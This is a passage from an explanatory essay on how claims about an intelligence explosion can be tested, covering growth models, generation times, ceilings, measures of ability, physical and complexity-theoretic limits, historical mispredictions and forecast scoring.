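Suppose instead that each gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the round, giving 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The first two gains are the same as in Chalmers's example. By the fourth round the machines are 22 per cent better than the first one, which is already more than his series ever reaches. They eventually pass every finite level, but extremely slowly. Ability takes about 620 rounds to double and about six billion to rise tenfold. Even at one round a second, the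 tenfold rise would take about 190 years.

A critic can therefore say that returns will diminish without claiming that there is a ceiling. Critics who expect gains to shrink as fast as Chalmers's believe that this way of improving machines has a ceiling, though another way might not. If they expect the slower decline instead, they think machines can improve forever, but they have almost as strong a reason to expect no explosion.

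The growth equation with *r* below 1 also describes diminishing returns without a ceiling. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in models of this form, because the rate is always a power of the ability and so never falls to zero. He calls this a by-product of a simple equation and says that more flexible ones can easily level off. The choice of equation therefore can't show whether real progress has a ceiling, and finding out whether AI research levels off requires evidence about AI research itself.

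### How long each round takes

The six billion rounds would take 190 years at one round a second but half a billion years at one a month. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, meaning the time the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps build. He argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but most feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. The noise seems to swell smoothly, and a smooth curve describes steps that short well enough. A step in AI research, however, may take months or years.

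In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an intelligence explosion in which each generation of computers takes less time to develop than the last. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the next in six months. The tenth doubling takes a day and a half and leaves the computers about a thousand times as fast as at the start. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on add up to four years, so there are infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year.

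The example assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, which has not been true of Moore's law. If the amount rises with each doubling, the pace of growth depends on how steeply it rises, even with no ceiling. If each doubling needed one and a half times as much research as the last, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and speed would reach infinity after eight years. If each needed twice as much, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, so every doubling would take two years and growth would be exponential. If each needed three times as much, the doublings would take 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and so on, and a thousandfold rise would take about 227 years.

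Ord proves that in a model with separate rounds, ability reaches infinity by a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Ability is still finite after any finite number of rounds, so infinitely many rounds have to fit in before the date. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough. Their total grows without limit, so ability is finite on every date, however large the gains are.

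If generation times shrink fast enough, even tiny gains can take ability to infinity in a finite time. With the earlier series of gains, which begins 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, ability reaches infinity within two years if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. With Chalmers's gains and the same generation times, ability would still stop at about 21 per cent above the start. No real laboratory could halve its generation time for ever, but the comparison shows that a series of gains doesn't determine how fast ability grows.

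Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and finding better ways to train models takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. But the scaffold is only a small part of the system, so he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model also improves.

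Suppose nobody can make a new generation of chips in less than three months. Solomonoff's doublings then take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling also takes three months. The computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and about a thousand times as fast after five years and three months. The minimum generation time prevents their speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays the thousandfold rise by only fifteen months.

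A fixed delay has a similar effect in a continuous model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model AI software that improves itself with an exponent of 1.39. At its initial growth rate, the software's quality would double in four and a half months. If improvements speed up research immediately, quality reaches infinity in under 17 months. With any delay in putting improvements to use, however short, quality stays finite on every date. But with a three-month delay, the logarithm of quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software a thousand times as good as at the start would be a million times as good after 6.4 months and a trillion times as good after another 6.4. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

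In the same model, developers can also prevent the rise to infinity by choosing what AI systems work on. If they always kept half of the AI workforce on other work, such as safety research, the rise would still happen, but after about 44 months instead of under 17. If they diverted a growing share, reaching 47 per cent when software was ten times as good as at the start and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times as good, growth would be only exponential. Someone who expected developers to do this could deny the singularity without claiming any limit on machines.

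In Ord's model, if the gain in each round rises faster than ability itself and generation times can't shrink to nothing, ability usually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if ability grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year and still be finite on every later date.

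Such growth is possible even in a continuous model. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes more when they have more colleagues to share results with, the rate might be proportional to *A* multiplied by its logarithm. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### How an explosion could end

Ord describes a plausible course for an explosion that ends in a plateau. With Solomonoff's computers and a minimum generation time of three months, it would go like this:

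1. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years.
2. AI systems take over the research, and the doublings take less and less time. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The doublings can't get any shorter than three months. Growth is exponential again, but eight times as fast as before.
4. The computers approach some ceiling and the curve levels off.

A critic who predicts only the fourth stage is right about how the process ends, but the second and third stages could still raise ability a thousandfold or more. Human population has already gone through something similar. According to the economist Michael Kremer, whom Ord cites, the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to its size over most of the last million years. The 1960 model that implied an infinite population by 2026 was fitted to two thousand years of such growth. Its prediction failed,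 but the earlier acceleration took humans from a rare species to billions of people.

The levelling off in the fourth stage could have two causes. Machines might run out of room for improvement as they approached the best possible design. Or they might become so large and complicated that each one was harder to improve, in which case progress could stop far short of the best design. In the equation with a ceiling at 1,000, the term that slows growth is a thousandth of the term that drives it when *A* is 1, but the two are equal when *A* is 1,000. A slowing effect can therefore be present from the start but too small to notice.

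Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. They apply to very different things.

| Ceiling | Why it might exist | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and may be unable to predict chaotic events | Every possible machine |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow | Machines built with the matter and energy within reach |
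| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Silicon chips |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Neural networks |
| Training data | There is little data on some subjects, especially on knowledge that people can't put into words | Systems that learn from that data |
| The starting AI | Flaws in the first system may hold back all its successors | One line of machines |

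Only the ceiling in the top row applies to all technology, whatever its resources. Someone who relies on this ceiling also has to show that it lies below superintelligence, and the limits Ord mentions don't establish that. For example, a machine that couldn't predict the weather a year ahead could still be a far better scientist than any human.

The second ceiling depends on how much matter and energy machines can reach, and is probably very high. Each of the other four applies to a particular method, body of data or starting point, so a critic who relies on one of them can say "never" only by also claiming that nobody will ever find a way around it.

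These ceilings also matter to people who expect an explosion. Ord complains that they sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so picture its result as a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. The explosion might stop much lower, and explosions that began with different AI systems might stop at different levels.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

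The shape of every curve so far depends on how people measure ability, and they have no agreed unit. Chess ratings, for example, are based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same progress may look linear to a researcher who plots ratings and exponential to one who plots the odds.

Ord shows that if a quantity grows past every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The two researchers, who use different scales, could therefore disagree about whether growth was exponential, but they would have to agree about whether it reached infinity.

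Whether there is a ceiling can depend on the measure used. A machine that does 90 per cent of its tasks correctly fails once in every ten. At 99 per cent it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent once in a thousand. The percentage can't go above 100, but the number of tasks per failure has no upper limit. If the machine became perfectly reliable on some date, the number of tasks per failure would go to infinity on that date, even though nothing impossible had happened.

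Ord thinks the same could be true of the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. Such a model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and other systems might do much harder tasks.

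Hutter gives an example in the opposite direction, a chess program that scores 0.9 on a scale where perfect play is 1 and improves steadily until it is perfect. Dividing 1 by the program's distance from a perfect score turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new score goes to infinity, but Hutter doubts that this is a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program that scores 0.999 plays only slightly better than one that scores 0.998.

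A critic who says that ability has a ceiling should therefore say which measure of ability has it. No machine can answer more than 100 per cent of the questions on a test correctly, but that doesn't show how capable machines can become. The date on which a machine first does a particular thing, such as designing a better chip than any human team can, doesn't depend on the measure. Two people who draw differently shaped curves can still compare their predictions by saying when they expect that to happen.

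### Faster progress without an explosion

Ord warns that progress may not be manageable even if it doesn't explode, which is easy to overlook because the shape of the curve has attracted so much attention. If AI made research ten times as fast and did nothing else, the curve would keep its shape and any ceiling would stay where it was, but each year would bring as much progress as human researchers alone would have made in ten.

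In the growth equation, this amounts to multiplying *k* by ten and leaving *r* alone. With *r* = 1/2, the 500-fold rise that took 427 years would take about 43. The percentage growth rate still falls throughout, so a critic who had predicted that growth would never accelerate in this sense would have been right.

The danger comes from everything that doesn't speed up along with AI progress. If safety researchers, company boards and legislatures kept working at their usual pace, they would have a tenth of the time to deal with each advance. New models might also come in larger jumps, leaving people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. And a company with a three-month lead over its rivals would be as far ahead as a company with a lead of two and a half years is today.

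## How claims about what is possible are tested

A single working example proves that something is possible, but the lack of one, however long it lasts, does not prove it impossible. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, which was long enough to prove that powered flight was possible. Even a thousand years of failed attempts would not have proved it impossible, because someone could still have succeeded the year after.

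Failed attempts to build something can be evidence that it is impossible. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a certain machine is possible, and that if it is, each decade of work has a 10 per cent chance of producing it. After ten decades of failure, she should put the chance that it is possible at about 26 per cent. The figure never reaches zero, and it falls only if the work had a real chance of succeeding. Decades of failure to build superintelligence on computers far weaker than today's are therefore weak evidence that nobody can build it.

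To show that something is impossible, a critic needs a law of nature or a theorem that rules out every way of doing it and whose assumptions hold in the real case. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, so the critic must find a limit that is above the human level or applies to machines but not to brains.

### Physical limits on computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always gives off some heat. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it puts it in the same state whichever it was in before. That reduces the disorder of the memory, so by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The minimum heat is

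*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so this comparison overstates the gap, but even if each one erased a thousand, the chip would still use about 240,000 times the minimum.

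The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows exactly how much it computes. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith gives a rough range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 10¹⁵, each operation would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is about a thirty-fifth of what the chip uses and about seven million times the minimum for one bit. At 10¹⁷, each operation would take about 70,000 times that minimum.

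Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything while it works, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. So even a chip that reached Landauer's minimum for each bit it erased would not necessarily be the most efficient computer possible.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived limits that apply to any computer design. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to change from one state to a clearly different one, where *h* is Planck's constant. It can therefore do at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its own mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁵ times the speed of the H100. It would also be much hotter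 than the centre of the Sun, and nobody knows how to build one. Lloyd's figure is an upper limit for a computer of that mass, and it may not be possible to get near it.

In a later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same physics to all the matter in the universe. He calculated that the universe can have done at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. A set of 400 switches, each either on or off, has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible settings, so nothing in the universe could have tried them all. Programs still routinely solve practical puzzles with many thousands of switches, because they can rule out huge numbers of settings without trying them.

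We can infer a limit on an ability from a limit on computation only if we know the minimum computation the ability requires, and nobody knows that minimum for superintelligence. The human brain runs on 20 watts, and a large data centre can draw more than a million times as much power. Known physical limits therefore give very little reason to think that machine ability has a ceiling near the human level.

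### Theorems and their assumptions

For two thousand years, people tried to find a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with compasses and an unmarked ruler. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that people "knew" this was impossible long before they had a proof, or even knew what one would look like. Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837. His theorem covers every construction with those tools, including those nobody has thought of. It doesn't rule out using other tools, and Archimedes had already described a way to do it with two marks on the ruler.

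Gasarch, who writes the blog with Lance Fortnow, was discussing a much newer limit. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.25. A month later it proved that no method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can achieve a lower power. The proof doesn't cover methods that work directly on the bits of a number, which computers can also do. Gasarch says most people would bet that the same limit holds for those methods, but nobody has proved it.

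The theorem that bears most directly on AI comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data that pair situations with things a person might do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program of limited length that picks a human-like response noticeably more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can find such a program in a feasible amount of time once the situations are complicated enough.

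They prove that the task is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

The argument uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program always predicts the answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The problem is hard because of a result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. If Dr Ingenia had a quick learning method that worked on any data, she could run it on the examples. If the resulting program predicted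 well, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second would be. Her method would therefore solve a problem that almost everyone thinks has no quick solution.

The weak point is the phrase "on any data". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof concerns a method that works on every source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is a single source with a lot of structure. For example, people's moves in a chess game nearly always follow the rules. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance.

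Guerzhoy shows that the proof would work equally well if "human-like behaviour" were replaced by "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Neural networks learned to label those photographs more than a decade ago. The proof would even show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that real engineers have a harder task than Dr Ingenia, because they lack perfect data and an unlimited choice of method. But the proof also makes her task harder than theirs, because it requires her method to cope with data that no human would produce. Guerzhoy doesn't prove that machines can learn to behave like people, and he allows that someone may yet repair the proof. That would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that no learning method is well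 suited to it, both of which are very hard.

Even a repaired proof would not show that human-level AI is impossible in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. They deny that anyone could feasibly find it from data, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Their result also concerns machines that imitate people, whereas an intelligence explosion would need machines that are good at AI research, whether or not they behave like us.

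### Limits that depend on conjectures

Computer scientists often can't prove that a problem is hard, so they prove that it is hard if some conjecture is true. The best-known such conjecture is that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. One quick method for one suitable problem would disprove it, but proving it requires showing that every possible method fails. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that these methods include every neural network of feasible size, whatever its settings.

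A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names up to three switches, with a required position for each, and is met if at least one of them is in its required position. The task is to determine whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. If they are right, better methods could reduce the number of steps, but it would still grow exponentially with *n*.

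ETH was false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced a faster method in October 2026. Its running time is 2 to a power that grows roughly as

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)

As *n* grows, this shrinks as a fraction of *n*, so it eventually drops below *cn* for every fixed *c*. A computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is enough to refute ETH. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives another refutation, which one of Anthropic's Claude models found. By late November there was a simpler one, reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

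The main evidence for such conjectures had been that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. Gasarch says in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which publishes his notes from about 2024, that such a record is "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He finds another reason for believing P ≠ NP more convincing, which is that one quick method would solve every problem in NP at once. Many narrower conjectures lacked this kind of support.

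OpenAI's method proves that a faster way to solve the puzzle exists, but it is useless in practice. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Conversely, a proof of hardness may show only that a problem becomes infeasible when it is large enough, while the cases people care about are much smaller.

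Fortnow lists several results that depended on ETH or on its stronger version, SETH. SETH concerns puzzles whose conditions can name more switches, and it implies that no single method can cut the exponent in 2ⁿ by a fixed percentage for conditions of every length. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too. Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. He also named the Unique Games Conjecture, which has since been proved, according to Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026).

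| Claim | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among *n* people takes time exponential in *n* | ETH | It lost its support |
| Finding *k* mutual friends among *n* people takes about *n*ᵏ steps, give or take a constant factor in the exponent | ETH | It lost its support |
| Finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of *n* takes about *n*² steps, if each vector has slightly more than log *n* entries | SETH | It lost its support |
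| Finding the fewest edits that turn one text of length *n* into another takes about *n*² steps | SETH | It lost its support |
| In a network, no quick method can always find a set of points that touches every link and is less than twice the smallest possible size, by any fixed margin | Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP | It now depends only on P ≠ NP |
| No quick method solves 3-SAT | P ≠ NP | Still open |

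The claims that lost their support may still be true, but they need new evidence. The new method also does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it does not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the saving disappears.

P versus NP remains open. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. The result concerns methods that use only addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow says the techniques don't extend to P versus NP. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A commenter on his December post thinks this prediction is too confident, since AI may soon do hundreds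 of years of mathematical research in months.

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument never used ETH, so the refutation of ETH doesn't affect it. They rely on NP-hardness, and an NP-hard task is infeasible only if P ≠ NP or, strictly, if a slightly stronger conjecture about methods that use random numbers is true. That conjecture is still open, so their argument is as strong as it was before October, and Guerzhoy's objection still applies to it. But nobody can now use ETH to add that the learning would take exponential time.

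A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that superintelligence is impossible. Fortnow notes that such a proof would be compatible with programs and neural networks that work well on every problem people care about. Even if P = NP, engineers might not benefit, because the only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems could be too slow to use.

### Exploratory engineering

Lloyd calculated limits that no machine can exceed. The engineer Eric Drexler instead asks what future machines could do at a minimum, given known physics. He calls this exploratory engineering. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler's definition, in which he says he is exploring the "timeless implications of known physical law", not the "time-bound consequences of human actions".

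Fourmilab, a website that reviewed one of Drexler's books, describes three categories: what people have already done, what the laws of physics rule out, and everything else, which people could do if they worked out how and could afford it. A particle accelerator around the Earth's equator is in the third category, because no physical law forbids it but nobody plans to pay for it.

Drexler's model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems, but he could calculate how much fuel the rocket would need:

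*m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(*v*/*u*)

Here *m*₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, *m*₁ is its mass without fuel, *v* is the total change in speed it needs, and *u* is the speed of its exhaust. Modern figures are about 9.4 kilometres a second for *v*, which allows for gravity and air resistance, and 4.5 for *u*, so the ratio of *m*₀ to *m*₁ is about 8. Fuel would make up about 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch, which is difficult but not absurd, and using several stages makes it easier. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, a date nobody could have worked out from the equation.

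Drexler is equally careful about dates in his own field, building things with atomic precision. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* says he would not rely on the technology to solve climate change because the time it would take to develop "is unknown". The summary of his 2013 lecture *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* says his method can answer only a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

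A design on paper is weaker evidence than a working machine, because the designer may have overlooked something. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler had, because atoms would stick to the tools meant to place them. Rockets were easier to assess on paper, because a few well-understood quantities determine whether one can reach orbit. Nobody has an equation that predicts how intelligent a machine will be from its design. Exploratory engineering can show that physics allows a computer much faster than a brain, but it can't yet show which program would make that computer superintelligent.

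### Newcomb, Rutherford and Clarke

In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published *The Outlook for the Flying Machine*. He doubted that anyone could build a flying machine from steel, cloth and wire "in the present state of our knowledge". He asked whether flight might be a problem like trisecting the angle, which people would eventually have to give up, but added that this conclusion wasn't a necessary one. He thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than any bird. People often misquote him as having said that flight was impossible.

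Newcomb's claim is more modest with this qualification, but it is still wrong. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were available when he wrote. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. But designers don't have to keep the same proportions, and a wing of a given size produces more lift at higher speeds. As with van Rooij and colleagues' proof, the mathematics is sound but its assumptions don't match the task.

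Rutherford's "moonshine" remark also came with a qualification. According to the report in *The Times* that Szilard read, Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms. He said that a single collision might release more energy than the proton had carried, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way". He was right, because protons and atomic nuclei repel each other, and most of the protons lose their energy without hitting a nucleus. But he went too far when he dismissed anyone who looked for power in transforming atoms, whatever the method. He can't have meant only the equipment of the time, since *The Times* reported that he had just asked what the prospects were twenty or thirty years ahead.

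Szilard realised that neutrons could get into a nucleus easily because they have no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could spread by itself. This was exploratory engineering, since he didn't know of any element that would do this. His experiments failed to find one, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that there was no longer any reason to keep up his patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons can split uranium. The existence proof did not come until December 1942, when a team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

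In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke uses Newcomb as an example of a "failure of nerve", in which someone has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke quotes him as ruling out any practical machine made from "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force", and replies that the known ones were enough. Rutherford is his example of a "failure of imagination", in which someone reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for an important one not yet discovered. Clarke concludes that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong".

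Clarke chose his examples because the experts in them were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including trisecting the angle. The Academy was right that all four are impossible, but physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the middle of the nineteenth century, and mathematicians didn't finish the proofs for the geometry problems until 1882. The Academy was relying largely on a long record of failed attempts, much like the computer scientists who believed ETH.

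The scope of an impossibility argument is a better guide than the age of the expert making it. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine that would do work without fuel, whatever its design or materials. Newcomb's geometry applied only to machines of the same shape, and Rutherford's calculation only to one way of releasing energy. Nobody has found a law or theorem that rules out every design for a superintelligent machine. The Academy had no such law against perpetual motion in 1775 either, but it could draw on centuries of serious attempts that had failed, and critics who call superintelligent machines impossible have no comparable record.

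## How claims about speed and date are tested

A claim that something will happen by a certain date is easier to test than a claim about what is possible, because the date eventually arrives. But the forecaster has to say what would count as success. A prediction that machines will overtake us "before long" can never be shown to be wrong, because there is always more time to wait.

A testable date claim has a defined event, a deadline and a probability. For example, the forecasting company FutureSearch gives a roughly 31 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report, before the end of 2027, that its AI has crossed one of DeepMind's two thresholds for automating or speeding up AI research. The document Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. At the end of 2027, anyone can check whether that has changed.

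To compare forecasters, we also need a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecast of 31 per cent scores (0.31 − 1)², or about 0.48, if Google DeepMind reports a crossing in time, and 0.31², or about 0.10, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

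Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they believe. If the chance is 31 per cent, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who says 10 per cent to sound more decisive can expect a worse score of 0.26. A single good score may be luck, so a fair test needs many forecasts.

The score doesn't explain why an event failed to happen. If Google DeepMind reports nothing by the deadline, its models may have fallen short, or it may have stopped the research or changed its thresholds. None of these would show that machines can't do AI research.

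### Waiting for the condition

A speed claim is harder to test because it can be checked only after its condition is met. If someone says the movers will have the piano upstairs within an hour of arriving, nobody can check until they arrive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) claims, for example, that an intelligence explosion could follow once AI systems are as good as experts at AI research and development (R&D). If AI never becomes that good, this claim will never be tested directly.

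Until then, the evidence is indirect. Researchers can measure how much work past improvements took, or how much AI already speeds up the people who build it. Both methods need a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses "effective compute", which compares two models by how much more computing power the older one's developers would have needed to match the newer one with the algorithms they had, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

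What counts as an explosion also depends on the definition, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several. The weakest requires only that today's AI help produce tomorrow's, which has been true for a long time. The strongest requires ability to become infinite in a finite time, which nobody could ever observe. An intermediate definition, "self-sustaining acceleration", requires AI to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. A company could run a good test of this by not hiring people or buying chips for a year, but none is likely to do so.

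### The record of past dates

Forecasts of superhuman machines have a poor record so far, although several deadlines are still to come. Chalmers collected most of the dates in the table. The two from the American historian Henry Adams and Kurzweil's date for the singularity come from *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025).

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date | Result by December 2026 |
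|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | Progress resembles "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 or earlier | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A singularity | Mid-2040s | Open |
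| Chalmers | 2010 | No human-level AI for three decades | 2040 | Open |

Adams started from the rate at which coal production doubled and extended the trend to human thought. Yudkowsky relied on trends in computer hardware. The trends were real, but neither forecaster could show that what he was predicting would keep pace with what he had measured.

Good's forecast is the easiest to score. He thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by 2000, which means he gave it a probability above one half. No such machine was built, so his Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. Yudkowsky's essay gave a date without a probability, so its score depends on how sure he was, and would be 1, the worst possible, if he was certain.

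Someone can accept that an intelligence explosion is possible and still reject the early dates for it, as Chalmers did in 2010. He thought the biggest obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His caution now looks excessive, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But these systems still fail at some work that people can manage, so whether his forecast has already failed depends on what counts as human-level AI.

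In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, the most common range. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI forecasts to be unreliable because people become good at forecasting when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years may have to wait that long to learn whether they were right. Their study is a good reason to distrust any single date, including a late one. It doesn't show that AI will always be twenty years away, because a correct forecast can follow many premature ones.

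### Asking the experts

Surveys avoid relying on whoever chooses to publish a prediction. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 AI could do everything people do at work better and more cheaply. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), who published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked other respondents when every occupation could be fully automated, and the 50 per cent date for that question was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap shows that the answers reflect the wording of the questions as much as expectations about AI.

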